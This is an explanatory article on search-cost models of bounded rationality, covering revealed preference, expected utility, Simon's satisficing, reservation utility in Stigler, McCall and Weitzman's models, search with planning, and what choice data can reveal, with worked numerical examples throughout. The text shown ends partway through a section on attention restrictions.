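# Bounded rationality with search costs: how the cost of examining options changes the theory of choice

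## What does the standard model of choice assume, and what does it leave out?

Bounded rationality is the study of choice by people with limited information, time and capacity to compute. One branch of it uses models with search costs, in which a person spends money, time or mental effort to learn what an option is worth. The amount they must spend affects which option they end up with. Economists built these models by amending an older theory in which learning requires no money, time or effort, and most of the models' vocabulary still comes from that theory.

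### Menus, choices and the weak axiom

Let X be a finite set of options. A menu is any non-empty collection of options from X, representing those open to the chooser on some occasion. A choice function c gives the option c(A) that the chooser would take from each possible menu A, including hypothetical menus, such as the one that would remain if a shop ran out of an item. The standard model adds a utility function u, which assigns each option a number, higher for options the chooser likes better. The model's central claim is that c(A) is always the option in A with the highest u.

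When no risk is involved, only the order of the utility numbers matters. MIT OpenCourseWare's microeconomics lecture notes, *Theory of Choice*, give a simple way to assign them for a finite set of options: u(x) is the number of options that x is at least as good as.

Nobody observes u directly. Economists observe choices and reason backwards, a practice that goes back to Paul Samuelson in 1938. If the chooser took x from a menu that also contained y, the economist infers that the chooser prefers x to y. This inference is revealed preference, and it would be useless if the next menu produced the opposite verdict. The weak axiom of revealed preference rules that out: if the chooser takes x when y is available, the chooser never takes y from a menu that contains x. (This version is for choosers who always settle on exactly one option. The MIT notes state a version that allows ties.)

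On a finite set, the axiom is equivalent to utility maximisation. A choice function satisfies it exactly when some complete and transitive ranking generates the choices. *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (Schenone, 2023) traces this result to Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen. For the core of the proof, suppose the chooser takes x over y and y over z when offered pairs. The axiom then rules out taking y from {x, y, z}, because the chooser took x over y, and rules out taking z, because the chooser took y over z. The chooser must therefore take x, and the axiom then forbids taking z from {x, z}. So the choices from pairs form a ranking. The chooser must also take the top-ranked option from any larger menu, because taking another option would contradict the choice between the two as a pair.

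A standard example of a violation comes from the decision theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. In Schenone's retelling, a diner who can have chicken or steak tartare orders chicken. When frog legs are also available, the same diner orders steak tartare. No utility function produces both choices, since the first requires chicken to rank above tartare and the second requires the reverse. The axiom is quite demanding even with three options. These make four menus with more than one item, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible patterns of choice, and only six of them (one for each strict ranking) satisfy the axiom.

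The diner's choice is reasonable, though. A restaurant that serves frog legs probably has a good kitchen, and tartare from a good kitchen is worth ordering. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes mention in passing the assumption that fails here, which is that the chooser learns nothing from the menu itself. The diner did not know how good the tartare was, and the frog legs were evidence of its quality that required no further search.

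### Lotteries and expected utility

Some options are uncertain even to a chooser who has studied them thoroughly. A lottery is an option that pays stated amounts with stated probabilities. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* loses €10 with probability one half and wins €20 with probability one half. If lottery P pays xᵢ with probability pᵢ, its expected utility is the probability-weighted average

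V(P) = Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ),

and the standard model has the chooser take the lottery with the highest V. If utility were just the number of euros, the example would score 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 20 = 5. A chooser who dislikes risk has a u that flattens out as the amounts grow, and scores it lower. The size of the gaps between utilities now matters as well as their order.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 which preferences have this form. The preferences must be complete and transitive, they must satisfy a continuity condition (no lottery is infinitely better than another), and they must satisfy the independence axiom. In words: if the chooser likes P at least as much as Q, then mixing each of them with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the comparison as it was. In symbols, with ≽ for "at least as good as", for every lottery R and every probability α,

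if P ≽ Q, then αP + (1 − α)R ≽ αQ + (1 − α)R.

Here αP + (1 − α)R stands for a two-stage lottery that gives the chooser P with probability α and R otherwise. To see the argument for the axiom, suppose the chooser picks P or Q before a coin flip. If the coin lands heads, the chooser plays the lottery they picked, and if it lands tails, they play R. The pick makes no difference after tails, so it should depend only on what happens after heads. Independence is the most contested of the conditions as a description of behaviour. Maurice Allais in 1953 and Daniel Ellsberg in 1961 described choices that conflict with expected utility, and the alternative theories that followed all abandon independence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

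A lottery differs from an option that the chooser hasn't looked at yet. With a lottery, the chooser knows every outcome and its probability, and looking further would reveal nothing. An unopened job offer, however, contains a salary that the chooser could learn by opening the envelope. Expected utility can describe the job offer too, but only if the modeller treats opening the envelope as an action with its own consequences, including a cost. The textbook version of the model doesn't include this action.

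### Three things the chooser gets for free

The model therefore assumes that the chooser already knows u(x) for every x on the menu. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon, an American political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, described what the classical model requires. The chooser must attach a definite pay-off to every possible outcome, rank all the pay-offs consistently, and know either what each option leads to or the probability of each of its possible outcomes. Simon saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people do or could perform these computations in choices of any complexity.

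Revealed preference also assumes that people examine every available option, and inferring preferences from choices goes wrong when they don't. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) gives the example of someone who picks the best item on the first page of search results because reading every page would take too long. The person's favourite is on a later page, so an observer who knows the full list wrongly concludes that the person prefers the chosen item to the favourite. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) gives a more extreme example, in which a recruiter receives two candidates' files in alphabetical order and takes the top one without reading either. The observer wrongly concludes that the recruiter thinks candidate A is better than candidate B.

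These two cases involve different costs. The person at the search engine never found the favourite, while the recruiter had both files but had not done the work of reading them to see what each candidate was worth.

Computing the best plan is a separate cost, and it can be enormous even when the other two are zero. In chess the rules fix every legal move and both players can see the whole position, so there are no options to find and no hidden facts to uncover. Yet Simon estimated that sixteen moves from a middle-game position, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. He cut the number to fewer than 100 by looking for clearly winning positions and testing only the lines that seemed to lead there. Selling a house is a more ordinary example. The seller knows the value of each offer when it arrives, but still has to decide which offers to refuse. An appendix to Simon's paper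 derives the best acceptance price for each day by working backwards from the last one, but to use the formula the seller needs practically complete information about the offers likely to come on every later day.

Valuing and computing are not always clearly distinct. In a 1967 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, the statistician Leonard Savage imagined a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows logically from things the person already knows, so strict expected utility theory requires the person to calculate it, even when the calculation costs more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking. He suspected that trying to do so would lead to paradox, but could not prove it.

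Other writers draw up slightly different lists. Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), names three ways real choosers fall short of omniscience: they don't know all the options, they are uncertain about relevant outside events, and they can't calculate the consequences. These roughly match finding, valuing and computing. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) summarises the economist Roy Radner's list, which consists of observation, computation, memory, communication and delay. The distinction matters because most models include one kind of cost and ignore the others. The usual search model assigns a cost k to each option examined, which lumps finding and valuing together, and assumes that the chooser can work out an optimal search plan at no cost.

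### Simon's alternative

Simon wanted a theory of choice that people could follow with the information and computing power they have. *Simon's bounded rationality* (Giarlotta and Petralia, 2024) points out that the phrase "bounded rationality" does not appear in his 1955 paper and dates from 1957.

Simon's model mainly simplifies the pay-offs. The chooser sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory instead of placing them on a fine scale of utilities. A person selling a house might regard $15,000 as acceptable and anything above it as satisfactory. Simon raises the objection that the seller would surely prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even though both are satisfactory. Part of the reply is that the seller may never have to choose between the two, because offers come in one at a time and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next.

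The resulting procedure, called satisficing, is to examine options one by one and take the first that is good enough. Simon wrote only of "satisfactory" alternatives in 1955, and introduced the verb "satisfice" in 1956. An option is good enough if it meets the chooser's aspiration level, which rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. A seller whose minimum acceptable price is too high will therefore eventually lower it and sell.

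Rubinstein and Salant state the rule as a choice from a list instead of a set. The chooser takes the first satisfactory option on the list, or the last option if none is satisfactory. Suppose three options have utilities 5, 8 and 9 and the aspiration level is 7. A chooser who meets them in that order picks the option with utility 8, but picks the one with utility 9 if the order is reversed. The menu is the same in both cases, so a choice function, which depends only on the menu, cannot describe this person's choices.

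Satisficing requires neither a probability distribution over the options still to come nor an estimate of what further search would cost. In George Stigler's 1961 theory of search, a used-car buyer needs both, because the buyer keeps looking until the cost of one more look equals its expected return. Simon had considered this approach and thought it described people poorly, since they generally do not know their search costs. Scholars have long disputed whether satisficing is a form of optimisation once every cost is counted. In the 1978 lecture, Simon conceded that in the long run a well-adjusted aspiration level might lead to the same choices as optimal search.

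### Choosing a procedure

Many later models keep the idea of maximising and change what the chooser maximises over. In the standard model the chooser picks the option x with the highest u(x). In the amended model the chooser picks a procedure h, and the best procedure is the one that maximises

E[u(the option h selects)] − E[the cost of running h],

where E is the expected value, taken over everything the chooser doesn't yet know. "Take the option you already have" is a procedure. So is "look at everything and take the best", and so is satisficing with an aspiration level of 7. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, use this criterion to study human thinking as the best use of limited computational resources. The formula in *Resource-rational analysis* ranges only over procedures that the brain in question can run, which is a real restriction, since the best procedure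 on paper may be beyond anybody. If every procedure is available and costs nothing, looking at everything wins and the standard model comes back as a special case.

Subtracting cost from utility makes sense only if both are measured in the same units. That assumption is reasonable when both are sums of money, but less so when the cost is boredom or a headache.

A small example has all the parts. The chooser holds an option worth 7. A second option pays 10 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, and the chooser can find out which by inspecting it, at cost k. There are three sensible procedures:

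| Procedure | Expected utility of the result | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first option | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Switch without looking | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Inspect, then take the better one | 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 7 = 7.9 | k | 7.9 − k |

Switching blind is clearly a bad idea. Inspection helps only in the three cases out of ten where the second option turns out to be worth 10, and there it gains the chooser 3, so on average it gains 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. The chooser should inspect if k is below 0.9 and keep the 7 if k is above it. (With a whole row of unexamined options the chooser faces this comparison again after every inspection, and the answer becomes an optimal stopping rule.)

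Now let k be 1. The chooser keeps the 7 without inspecting the other option, because inspecting it would leave 6.9 on average after subtracting k. In three cases out of ten, the other option is worth 10. When it is, an observer who knows this but doesn't know about k will conclude either that the chooser made a mistake and lost 3 units of utility, or that the chooser prefers 7 to 10. Both conclusions are wrong. The chooser prefers 10 to 7 and would have taken the 10 if its value had been visible.

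If k then drops to 0.5 and the second option is again worth 10, the chooser inspects it and takes it. The observer has now seen the chooser pick different options from the same menu, which violates the weak axiom even though the chooser's utilities never changed.

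## When should a chooser stop looking at options?

When only one option is unexamined, the chooser examines it if the expected improvement exceeds the cost. In the standard search model, the same comparison gives the right answer when a hundred options are unexamined, so the chooser doesn't need to count the value of being able to look again after a disappointing look.

### The reservation utility

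Suppose all the options look alike before they are examined. The chooser treats each one's utility z as an independent draw from a known distribution F, and pays k to learn it. Search is sequential, so after every look the chooser decides whether to pay for another. Search is also with recall, meaning the chooser can go back to any option already examined. In the lecture slides *Search and Satisficing*, Dean (2017) solves this problem by working backwards from the last option.

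Let y be the best utility found so far, and suppose one option remains. Looking at it helps only if z turns out to be higher than y, and then it helps by z − y. The expected gain is therefore E[max(z − y, 0)], which shrinks as y grows. At one particular value of y the gain exactly equals the cost, and this value is the reservation utility r:

E[max(z − r, 0)] = k.

The chooser should look at the last option if y is below r and stop if y is above it.

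Now suppose two options remain. If y is below r, the chooser should look, since looking once and then stopping already beats stopping now. If y is above r, the best utility in hand will still be above r after another look, so the chooser will stop before the last option. A single look followed by stopping isn't worth k when y is above r, so the chooser should stop now. The cutoff with two options left is therefore r again, and the same argument works for any larger number.

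This is why r depends only on F and k. A buyer on a lot with 1,000 cars should accept the same cars as a buyer on a lot with ten. The larger lot is still better, because the buyer is less likely to run out of cars before finding one above r. But the extra cars matter only to a buyer who hasn't yet found one, and that buyer would keep looking anyway.

The optimal rule is thus to take the first option worth at least r, and to go back to the best one if none is. This is satisficing with r as the aspiration level, even though the chooser optimises perfectly. The derivation also determines the aspiration level, which Simon's version leaves to experience. Dean's *Bounded Rationality Lecture 1* shows that r falls as k rises and goes up one for one with the mean of F. A higher variance with the same mean also raises r, at least for what Dean calls well-behaved distributions, because it makes the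 good options better and the bad ones worse, and the chooser can reject the bad ones.

This argument depends partly on recall. Simon's house seller, who cannot return to earlier offers, needs a different acceptance price for each day. Other changes to the set-up also move the cutoff, such as search costs that rise with each look or a distribution that the chooser has to learn while searching. In the paper *Search and Satisficing* (not the slides of the same title), Caplin, Dean and Martin derive a falling cutoff for a setting where later choices are less and less likely to count. They also estimated cutoffs in the laboratory and found that these rose with menu size, contrary to the theory.

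### A worked case

Let utilities be uniform between 0 and 1. An option beats r with probability 1 − r, and when it does, it beats it by (1 − r)/2 on average. The equation for r becomes

(1 − r)²/2 = k, so r = 1 − √(2k).

With k = 0.02, r is 0.8. One option in five is good enough, so a chooser with unlimited options examines five on average. The accepted option is worth between 0.8 and 1, with an average of 0.9. Examining five options costs 0.1, so the average net payoff is 0.8.

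The net value of searching equals the cutoff, r, because options are unlimited. A chooser who refuses an option is back at the start, so continuing to search has the same net value as starting did. The chooser should therefore refuse any option worth less than that value and accept any worth more.

If k quadruples to 0.08, r drops to 0.6. On average, the chooser now examines 2.5 options, half as many as before, accepts one worth 0.8 and nets 0.6.

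A finite menu leaves the cutoff at 0.8 (for k = 0.02) but slightly lowers the net value. With ten options, there is about an 11 per cent chance that none reaches 0.8, and the chooser must then take the best of the ten. The average net value is 0.79 with ten options and 0.76 with five.

Without recall, the cutoff does depend on how many options remain, assuming the chooser must end up with one of them. A chooser who refuses the second-to-last option must take the last one, which has an expected value of 0.5 minus the 0.02 search cost. The chooser should therefore accept the second-to-last option, which has one option remaining after it, if its value is above 0.48. The cutoff is about 0.60 with two options remaining and 0.66 with three, and it approaches 0.8 as the number grows.

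### Stigler's fixed sample

The economic theory of search began with Stigler's (1961) *The Economics of Information*, which tried to explain why sellers charge different prices for the same thing. In February 1959, 27 Chicago dealers quoted prices from $2,350 to $2,515 for an identical Chevrolet. Stigler argued that prices differ because buyers don't know which seller is cheapest, and finding out takes time.

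In Stigler's model, the buyer visits n sellers and buys from the cheapest. If half the sellers ask $2 and half ask $3, a buyer who visits one seller pays $2.50 on average. A second visit lowers the expected price to $2.25, a third to $2.125 and a fourth to about $2.06. Each visit saves less than the one before, so the buyer should raise n until the next visit would cost more than it saves. The saving is per unit, so a visit saves more on large purchases. The cost is mostly time, which Stigler took to be more valuable to people with higher incomes.

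For prices uniform between 0 and 1, Stigler showed that the lowest of n has an average of 1/(n + 1). By the same reasoning the best of n uniform utilities averages n/(n + 1), and a fixed sample of n options nets

n/(n + 1) − nk.

At k = 0.02 the best sample is six, which nets 0.857 − 0.12, or about 0.74. The sequential searcher does better at both costs:

| | k = 0.02 | k = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Reservation utility | 0.8 | 0.6 |
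| Sequential search: average number examined | 5 | 2.5 |
| Sequential search: average utility accepted | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Sequential search: net value | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Best fixed sample | 6 | 3 |
| Fixed sample: average utility of the best | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Fixed sample: net value | 0.74 | 0.51 |

The sequential searcher examines fewer options than a chooser with a fixed sample and still ends up with a better one. A chooser who always samples six options examines five more even when the first is worth 0.97, and stops after the sixth even when all six are poor. Part of the gap comes from giving the sequential searcher an unlimited supply of options, but with only six available, sequential search still nets 0.77 at k = 0.02.

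A fixed sample does make sense when answers are slow. Someone who needs a roof repaired before winter may ask several builders for quotes at once, because waiting for each quote before requesting the next would take months. The formula's only search cost is k, so it leaves out the cost of this delay.

Stigler also saw that a buyer in an entirely new market doesn't know how much prices vary, and so can't tell how much search is worthwhile. Such a buyer would have to estimate the spread while searching, a problem Stigler left to others.

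### McCall's unemployed worker

McCall (1970), in *Economics of Information and Job Search*, applied sequential stopping to people looking for work. A worker gets one job offer in each period and either takes it or waits for another. Each offer costs k to get, which covers fares, forgone alternatives and the unpleasantness of looking. The lowest acceptable wage, now called the reservation wage, solves the same equation as r. Offers never run out in the basic model, so a wage that is too low in one period remains too low later, and recall makes no difference.

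McCall credits class notes by Kenneth Arrow for the derivation of the cutoff equation. McCall's new step was to interpret the length of the search as a spell of unemployment. If an offer is acceptable with probability p, the worker waits 1/p periods on average. In the uniform case with k = 0.02, the worker on average waits five periods and rightly turns down four jobs. QuantEcon's online lecture *Job Search I* credits the model with helping to transform how economists think about labour markets.

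In McCall's model, a worker may also choose not to search at all, because being out of work has some value of its own, from benefits and leisure. Suppose it is worth 0.7. At k = 0.02 searching is worth 0.8, so the worker looks for a job. At k = 0.08 searching is worth only 0.6, so the worker stays at home. The worker stops searching when k rises above (1 − 0.7)²/2 = 0.045. This threshold separates people who are between jobs and looking from "discouraged workers", who have given up. Making search cheaper could bring discouraged workers back, and so could training, which raises the wages on offer. If every wage went up by 0.2, searching at k = 0.08 would be worth 0.8. McCall guessed that cheaper information would cost less than training, but left the comparison to further research.

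A minimum wage has no effect on a searcher if it is below the reservation wage, because the worker would refuse those jobs without it. If it is higher, it removes jobs the worker would have taken. With k = 0.02 and a minimum of 0.9, the expected wait rises from five periods to ten. This result depends on McCall's assumption that jobs paying less than the minimum disappear. If employers raised the pay on those jobs instead, the wait could get shorter.

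We can also use the model to calculate how much a worker loses by being wrong about F. Suppose a worker believes that wages run from 0.1 to 1.1 when they really run from 0 to 1. At k = 0.02, this worker holds out for 0.9 and expects to wait five periods, but waits ten on average. The search nets 0.75 instead of 0.8. A worker who is too pessimistic by the same amount accepts anything above 0.7, waits only 3.3 periods and nets 0.78. In this example, the optimist loses about three times as much as the pessimist. However, McCall pointed out that pessimism can do more damage if it keeps a person from searching at all. The paper ends with a sketch of a worker who revises beliefs about wages after every offer, so the worker's cutoff changes during the search.

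### Unlike options and Pandora's boxes

In all these models the options look the same until the chooser examines them, so it doesn't matter which one comes first. In practice the order usually matters, because choosers already know some of the ways the options differ. A job seeker knows that one firm pays erratically and another pays a standard rate, and a house hunter knows which viewing requires a three-hour drive. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, worked out where to look first as well as when to stop.

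Weitzman's chooser, Pandora, faces several closed boxes. Box i costs kᵢ to open and holds a prize x with its own known distribution. Pandora can open the boxes in any order and stop at any time, but she keeps only the best prize found. In principle, she could plan by considering every possible set of closed boxes together with every possible best prize so far. With 20 boxes, there are more than a million such sets.

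The solution needs only one number per box. Each box gets its own reservation value rᵢ, from the same equation as before:

E[max(x − rᵢ, 0)] = kᵢ.

Pandora should open the closed box with the highest rᵢ first, then the next highest, and so on. She should stop as soon as the best prize she has found exceeds the rᵢ of every box still closed. When the boxes are all alike, this rule is the same as satisficing.

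The best box to open first can be the one with the lower average net payoff. Suppose box A pays 10 or 0 with equal chance and costs 1 to open, while box B pays 6 for certain and costs 0.5. If Pandora could open only one box, she would choose B, which nets 5.5, against an average of 4 for A. When she can open both, she should start with A because it has the higher reservation value, r. For A, 0.5 × (10 − r) = 1 gives r = 8, and for B, 6 − r = 0.5 gives r = 5.5.

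Calculating the expected payoff of each order confirms this. If Pandora opens A first, she pays 1. Half the time she finds 10 and stops; otherwise she opens B and nets 5.5 from it. Her expected payoff is −1 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5.5 = 6.75. If she opens B first, she has 6 in hand, which is below 8, so she opens A as well. She pays 1.5 in total for an even chance of 10 or 6, so her expected payoff is 6.5. In both orders she ends up with 10 half the time and 6 the other half. Opening A first is better by 0.25 because half the time she avoids paying 0.5 to open B.

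A risky box is a good place to start because it may end the search. B is the better fallback, but a fallback is just as good later. This also explains why the bad outcomes in a box have no effect on its place in the order. If the losing prize in A were 5 instead of 0, A would be worth much more on average, and its reservation value would still be 8. For a box that holds either a prize R (with probability p) or nothing, the formula simplifies to

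r = R − k/p = (pR − k)/p.

So of two boxes with the same expected net gain, Pandora should open the one with the smaller chance of success first.

In Weitzman's example, the option to explore first is the one that looks worse by every usual criterion. A company can develop one or both of two technologies but will use only one. Alpha would save 100 or 55 with equal chance, costs 15 to develop and takes one period. Omega would save 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing, costs 20 and takes two periods. The interest rate is 10 per cent. Alpha is cheaper, quicker and less risky, and has a higher average and a better worst case. Developed alone, alpha is worth an expected 55.5 and omega only 19.7. Yet the company should develop omega first, for an expected 56.3 against 55.9 if it starts with alpha. The order makes a difference of less than one per cent in this example.

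When the boxes differ, the standard for stopping also falls during the search. Before opening any box, Pandora would stop only for a prize above 8. Once she has opened A, she would stop for any prize above 5.5. Her standard falls because she has already opened the most promising box, though an observer might think she was discouraged.

### Why the index works, and when it fails

Weitzman proves the rule by induction on the number of closed boxes. Suppose the rule is right for m boxes, and consider m + 1. The argument for when to stop is the same as for identical options. For the order, suppose a plan starts with box b although box a has the highest reservation value. Weitzman compares it with a plan that opens a first, stops if the prize is at least as high as the next-highest reservation value, and otherwise opens b and then follows the rule. He subtracts the first plan's expected value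 from the second's and writes each cost in terms of its box's reservation value. The result is a sum in which no term is negative and one is strictly positive, so the plan that starts with a is better.

A later, shorter argument uses an imaginary backer who pays to open the boxes. In return, if Pandora takes the prize from box i, the backer keeps any part of it above rᵢ. By the definition of rᵢ, the backer receives at most kᵢ on average from an opened box, and receives exactly kᵢ only if Pandora never leaves behind a prize that exceeds its box's reservation value. The backer therefore breaks even at best, so Pandora does at least as well with the deal as without it.

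Under the deal, Pandora opens boxes for free, and a prize x in box i is worth the smaller of x and rᵢ to her. She can't get more than the average of the largest capped prize under any plan, so she can't get more without the backer either. The index rule reaches that limit. Because Pandora opens boxes in order of reservation value, a prize above its own box's reservation value is also above all the remaining reservation values. She therefore stops and takes it, and the backer breaks even. In the example, A's capped prize is 8 or 0 and B's is 5.5. The larger of the two averages 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5.5 = 6.75, as before.

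The result is more delicate than it looks. Weitzman warned that the rule "does not readily generalize", and listed the assumptions it depends on:

- The prizes are independent. If an empty box A made an empty box B more likely, opening A would also tell Pandora something about B, and a box might be worth opening mainly for what it revealed about the others.
- Pandora can open as many boxes as she likes. If she may open only one, she should choose B. If she may open m of them, choosing which m is a hard problem, although the rule still gives the right order once she has chosen.
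- She cares only about the average. Risk aversion pushes her towards safer boxes.
- She opens boxes one at a time, can return to earlier prizes, and collects nothing until she stops.

Pandora also has to open a box before taking what is inside. A 2018 model by Laura Doval drops this requirement. *Sequential Search with Planning* (Sonal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) explains that each box then needs a backup value as well as a reservation value. If the best prize in hand is below the backup value, Pandora takes the box unopened. If it is above the reservation value, she ignores the box. If it is between the two, she opens the box.

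Weitzman still expected something like the rule to hold in more realistic problems, and suggested using it as a rough way to rank projects before investing. The rule reduces computation because Pandora can calculate each rᵢ separately and never has to consider combinations of boxes.

### Paying to plan ahead

Pandora can also reach every box at any time. But an oil company can't develop a field before drilling it, and it may have to reserve rigs and obtain permits long before it knows whether it will need them. Sonal and colleagues study this kind of search, with boxes in a fixed order. Before starting, the searcher pays for a scope, the number of stages it will be able to reach. It can pay more to widen the scope later, and it can stop early but gets no refund.

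Their example has three stages. Each yields 100 or 0 with equal chance and costs 10 to inspect. A scope of one stage costs 10, two stages cost 25 and three cost 45. Suppose a firm has finished stage two and is deciding whether to continue. If it has already paid for all three stages, continuing costs only the inspection fee of 10, and its reservation value is 100 − 10/0.5 = 80. If it has paid for only two, it must spend another 10 to reach the third stage, and its reservation value is 100 − 20/0.5 = 60. With a fallback worth 70, the first firm would continue and the second would stop, even though they face the same prospects.

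One number per box is no longer enough, because the reservation value depends on the stage and on the scope already paid for. Sonal and colleagues prove that it never falls as the paid scope grows. The earlier payment makes the next stage cheaper to reach, so this differs from the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people persist because they have already spent money.

Working backwards gives expected net values of 52.5 if the firm initially pays for one stage, 42.5 for two and 25 for three. The firm should therefore pay for one stage and buy another only after a failure. It then inspects 1.75 stages on average, more than the one it initially paid for. The example's prices make this result close to inevitable, because three stages cost 30 in total when bought one at a time and 45 when bought in advance. Sonal and colleagues motivate the model with the opposite case, in which adding stages later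 costs more than committing to them early.

In the model, the firm never widens the scope if prizes follow a normal distribution and widening costs enough. It then never searches further than it planned, and on average it searches less than planned if it paid for two or more stages.

A narrow plan makes a firm settle for far less when most of the value lies in rare, enormous finds, even if the fee for the next stage is small. Suppose prizes average 100, inspecting one costs 10, and reaching the third stage requires a fee of 10. If the prizes follow an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, the formulas in *Sequential Search with Planning* give a reservation value of 230 for the firm with full scope and 161 for the firm that must still pay the fee. If they follow a Pareto distribution with a heavy tail (exponent 1.5), the values are about 1,480 and 370.

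## What can choices reveal when some options were never examined?

A search model predicts a choice from the chooser's utilities, search cost and search order. An observer usually has to infer the utilities from the choice, without having seen the search. The consideration set (the options the chooser examined) may be much smaller than the menu. Dean (2022), in *Bounded Rationality I*, describes a study of online book purchases using the browsing records of 152,000 people. The average buyer did not visit every bookshop, and in 37 per cent of cases the buyer did not use the cheapest one.

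### Almost anything fits

Suppose that choosers always take the best option in their consideration set, and that this set can be any non-empty part of the menu. No record of final choices can contradict this theory, because the observer can always suppose that the chooser examined only the option they took, which makes it the best in the set. This explanation works with every utility function, so the choices reveal nothing about preferences either. Masatlioglu and colleagues credit this observation to the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Data on how often the chooser takes each option don't help. *Revealed Attentional Interference* (2026) points out that an observer can match any choice frequencies by supposing that the chooser considers each option alone exactly as often as they choose it.

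Requiring the chooser to search optimally still rules out no final choices, provided the search order can change from menu to menu. Caplin and Dean (2008), in *Economic Insights from "Neuroeconomic" Data*, report that any final choices fit a simple model of optimal search. If every option is above the reservation utility, the chooser takes the first one they examine, and the observer can assume that they examined the chosen option first.

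If the search order and the reservation utility are fixed, satisficing does make a prediction, but the standard model makes the same one. Let the chooser always examine options in the order a, b, c, d. Their utilities are 5, 8, 9 and 6, and the reservation utility is 7. This chooser behaves exactly like a person who examines everything and has the ranking

b, c, d, a.

Dean constructs a general ranking by listing the options above the reservation utility in the order of search, then the rest from best to worst. If a menu contains satisfactory options, the chooser takes the first one they reach. If it contains none, they examine the whole menu and take the best option. In both cases, they choose the menu's highest-ranked option. Choices that follow a ranking satisfy the weak axiom, so this satisficer never violates it.

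The constructed ranking puts b above c, although the chooser would get 9 from c and 8 from b. The chooser makes this mistake with every menu that contains both, so the observer can't detect it.

An observer who knows the search order can learn a little more from choices. Rubinstein and Salant (2006), in *A model of choice from lists*, give two axioms similar to the classical ones for choice from menus. The axioms characterise choosers who rank the options, allowing ties, and take either the first or the last of the best options on the list. Deleting an option that such a chooser passes over never changes the choice. Reordering the list can change the choice, but only between tied options. Simon's satisficer fits this description, with all the satisfactory options tied at the top.

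Someone who takes b from the list (b, c) and c from the list (c, b) is treating the two as tied. They may like b and c equally, or they may have stopped at the first option that was good enough. Taking b could have been a mistake only in the second case, and the list data can't distinguish between the two cases.

### Records of the search

Caplin and Dean (2011), in *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, propose recording choice process data, which include the chooser's provisional selection at each moment as well as the final one. In the laboratory, the experimenter pays people according to what they had selected at a random moment they don't know in advance, so they have a reason to keep their current favourite selected throughout.

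A switch from y to x shows that the chooser prefers x to y, because they had already selected y and so knew about it. A final choice of x from a menu containing y doesn't show this, since the chooser may never have examined y.

Caplin and Dean (2010), in *Enhanced Choice Experiments*, use switches to test sequential search. In their model, the set of examined options can only grow, and the chooser always selects the best option in it. Choice process data fit this model if and only if the preferences shown by switches contain no cycle. If the chooser selects two options at once, they count as tied. A chooser who goes from x to y and back to x violates the condition. So does one who switches from y to x when only those two are available, but from x to y when z is available too. If the options are sums of money, the condition is that no switch goes to a smaller sum. Most switches in the experiments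 met this condition.

Satisficing adds a stopping rule, which makes some final choices informative. If the chooser switches away from x, the search must have continued after they found x, so x is below the reservation utility. If the same chooser ends up with x on another occasion, they found nothing satisfactory, so they must have examined the whole menu, and no option they rejected is better than x. Caplin and Dean add these comparisons to the ones from switches. The data fit satisficing exactly when the combined list contains no cycle.

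A chooser facing {x, y} selects x and then switches to y. Facing {x, y, z}, the same chooser selects x and keeps it. Sequential search can explain this if the chooser prefers y to x but didn't find y in the larger menu. Satisficing can't explain it, because the switch shows that x is not good enough to end a search. A satisficer who kept x would therefore have examined all of {x, y, z} and found y.

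If sequential search is the right model, the observer has identified a mistake without knowing any utilities. A satisficer's mistakes are harder to identify. A satisficer misses the best option only by stopping at another satisfactory one. Because the search ends there, the satisficer never switches between two satisfactory options, so choice process data never show which is better. Caplin, Dean and Martin avoided this problem by using options with known dollar values, written as sums that took effort to add.

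Websites can also record which options a person opened. Sato and Shirakawa (2024), in *Feasible Search Behavior*, work out which such records are consistent with optimal search. They start from Weitzman's model of Pandora's boxes but allow a box to give only a noisy signal of the prize inside. The observer knows how often the searcher opens each box but not how much she learns from it.

The test is simplest when each prize is either high or low and the boxes have identical prospects and costs. Let v₁ be the probability that she opens the box she opens most often, v₂ the probability for the next, and so on. These probabilities must add up to at least 1, since she has to open something. For every m up to the number of boxes, they must also satisfy

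v₁ + … + vₘ ≤ 1 + p + … + pᵐ⁻¹,

where p falls as the search cost k rises. If each prize is 1 or 0 with equal chance, p works out as 0.5/(0.5 + k).

Suppose there are two such boxes, and Pandora always opens one and opens the other 80 per cent of the time. An analyst who assumed that opening a box reveals its prize exactly would conclude that she searches too much, because she should then open the second only after finding a 0, which happens half the time. But if opening a box gives only a noisy signal, then for any search cost k up to 0.125, some signal makes her behaviour optimal. At k = 0.125, the signal has a 20 per cent chance of proving that the prize is 1, and otherwise lowers its expected value to 0.375. The reservation value is also 0.375, because 0.2 × (1 − 0.375) = 0.125, so Pandora loses nothing by opening the second box after the first signal lowers her estimate. The record therefore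 gives an upper limit on her search cost, but an analyst can't conclude from it that she searched too much without knowing what she learned from the boxes.

### Restrictions on attention

Masatlioglu and colleagues use only final choices and restrict the consideration set instead. Write Γ(A) for the options that the chooser notices in menu A. The restriction is that removing an unnoticed option makes no difference to what the chooser notices:

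if y is not in Γ(A), then Γ(A without y) = Γ(A).

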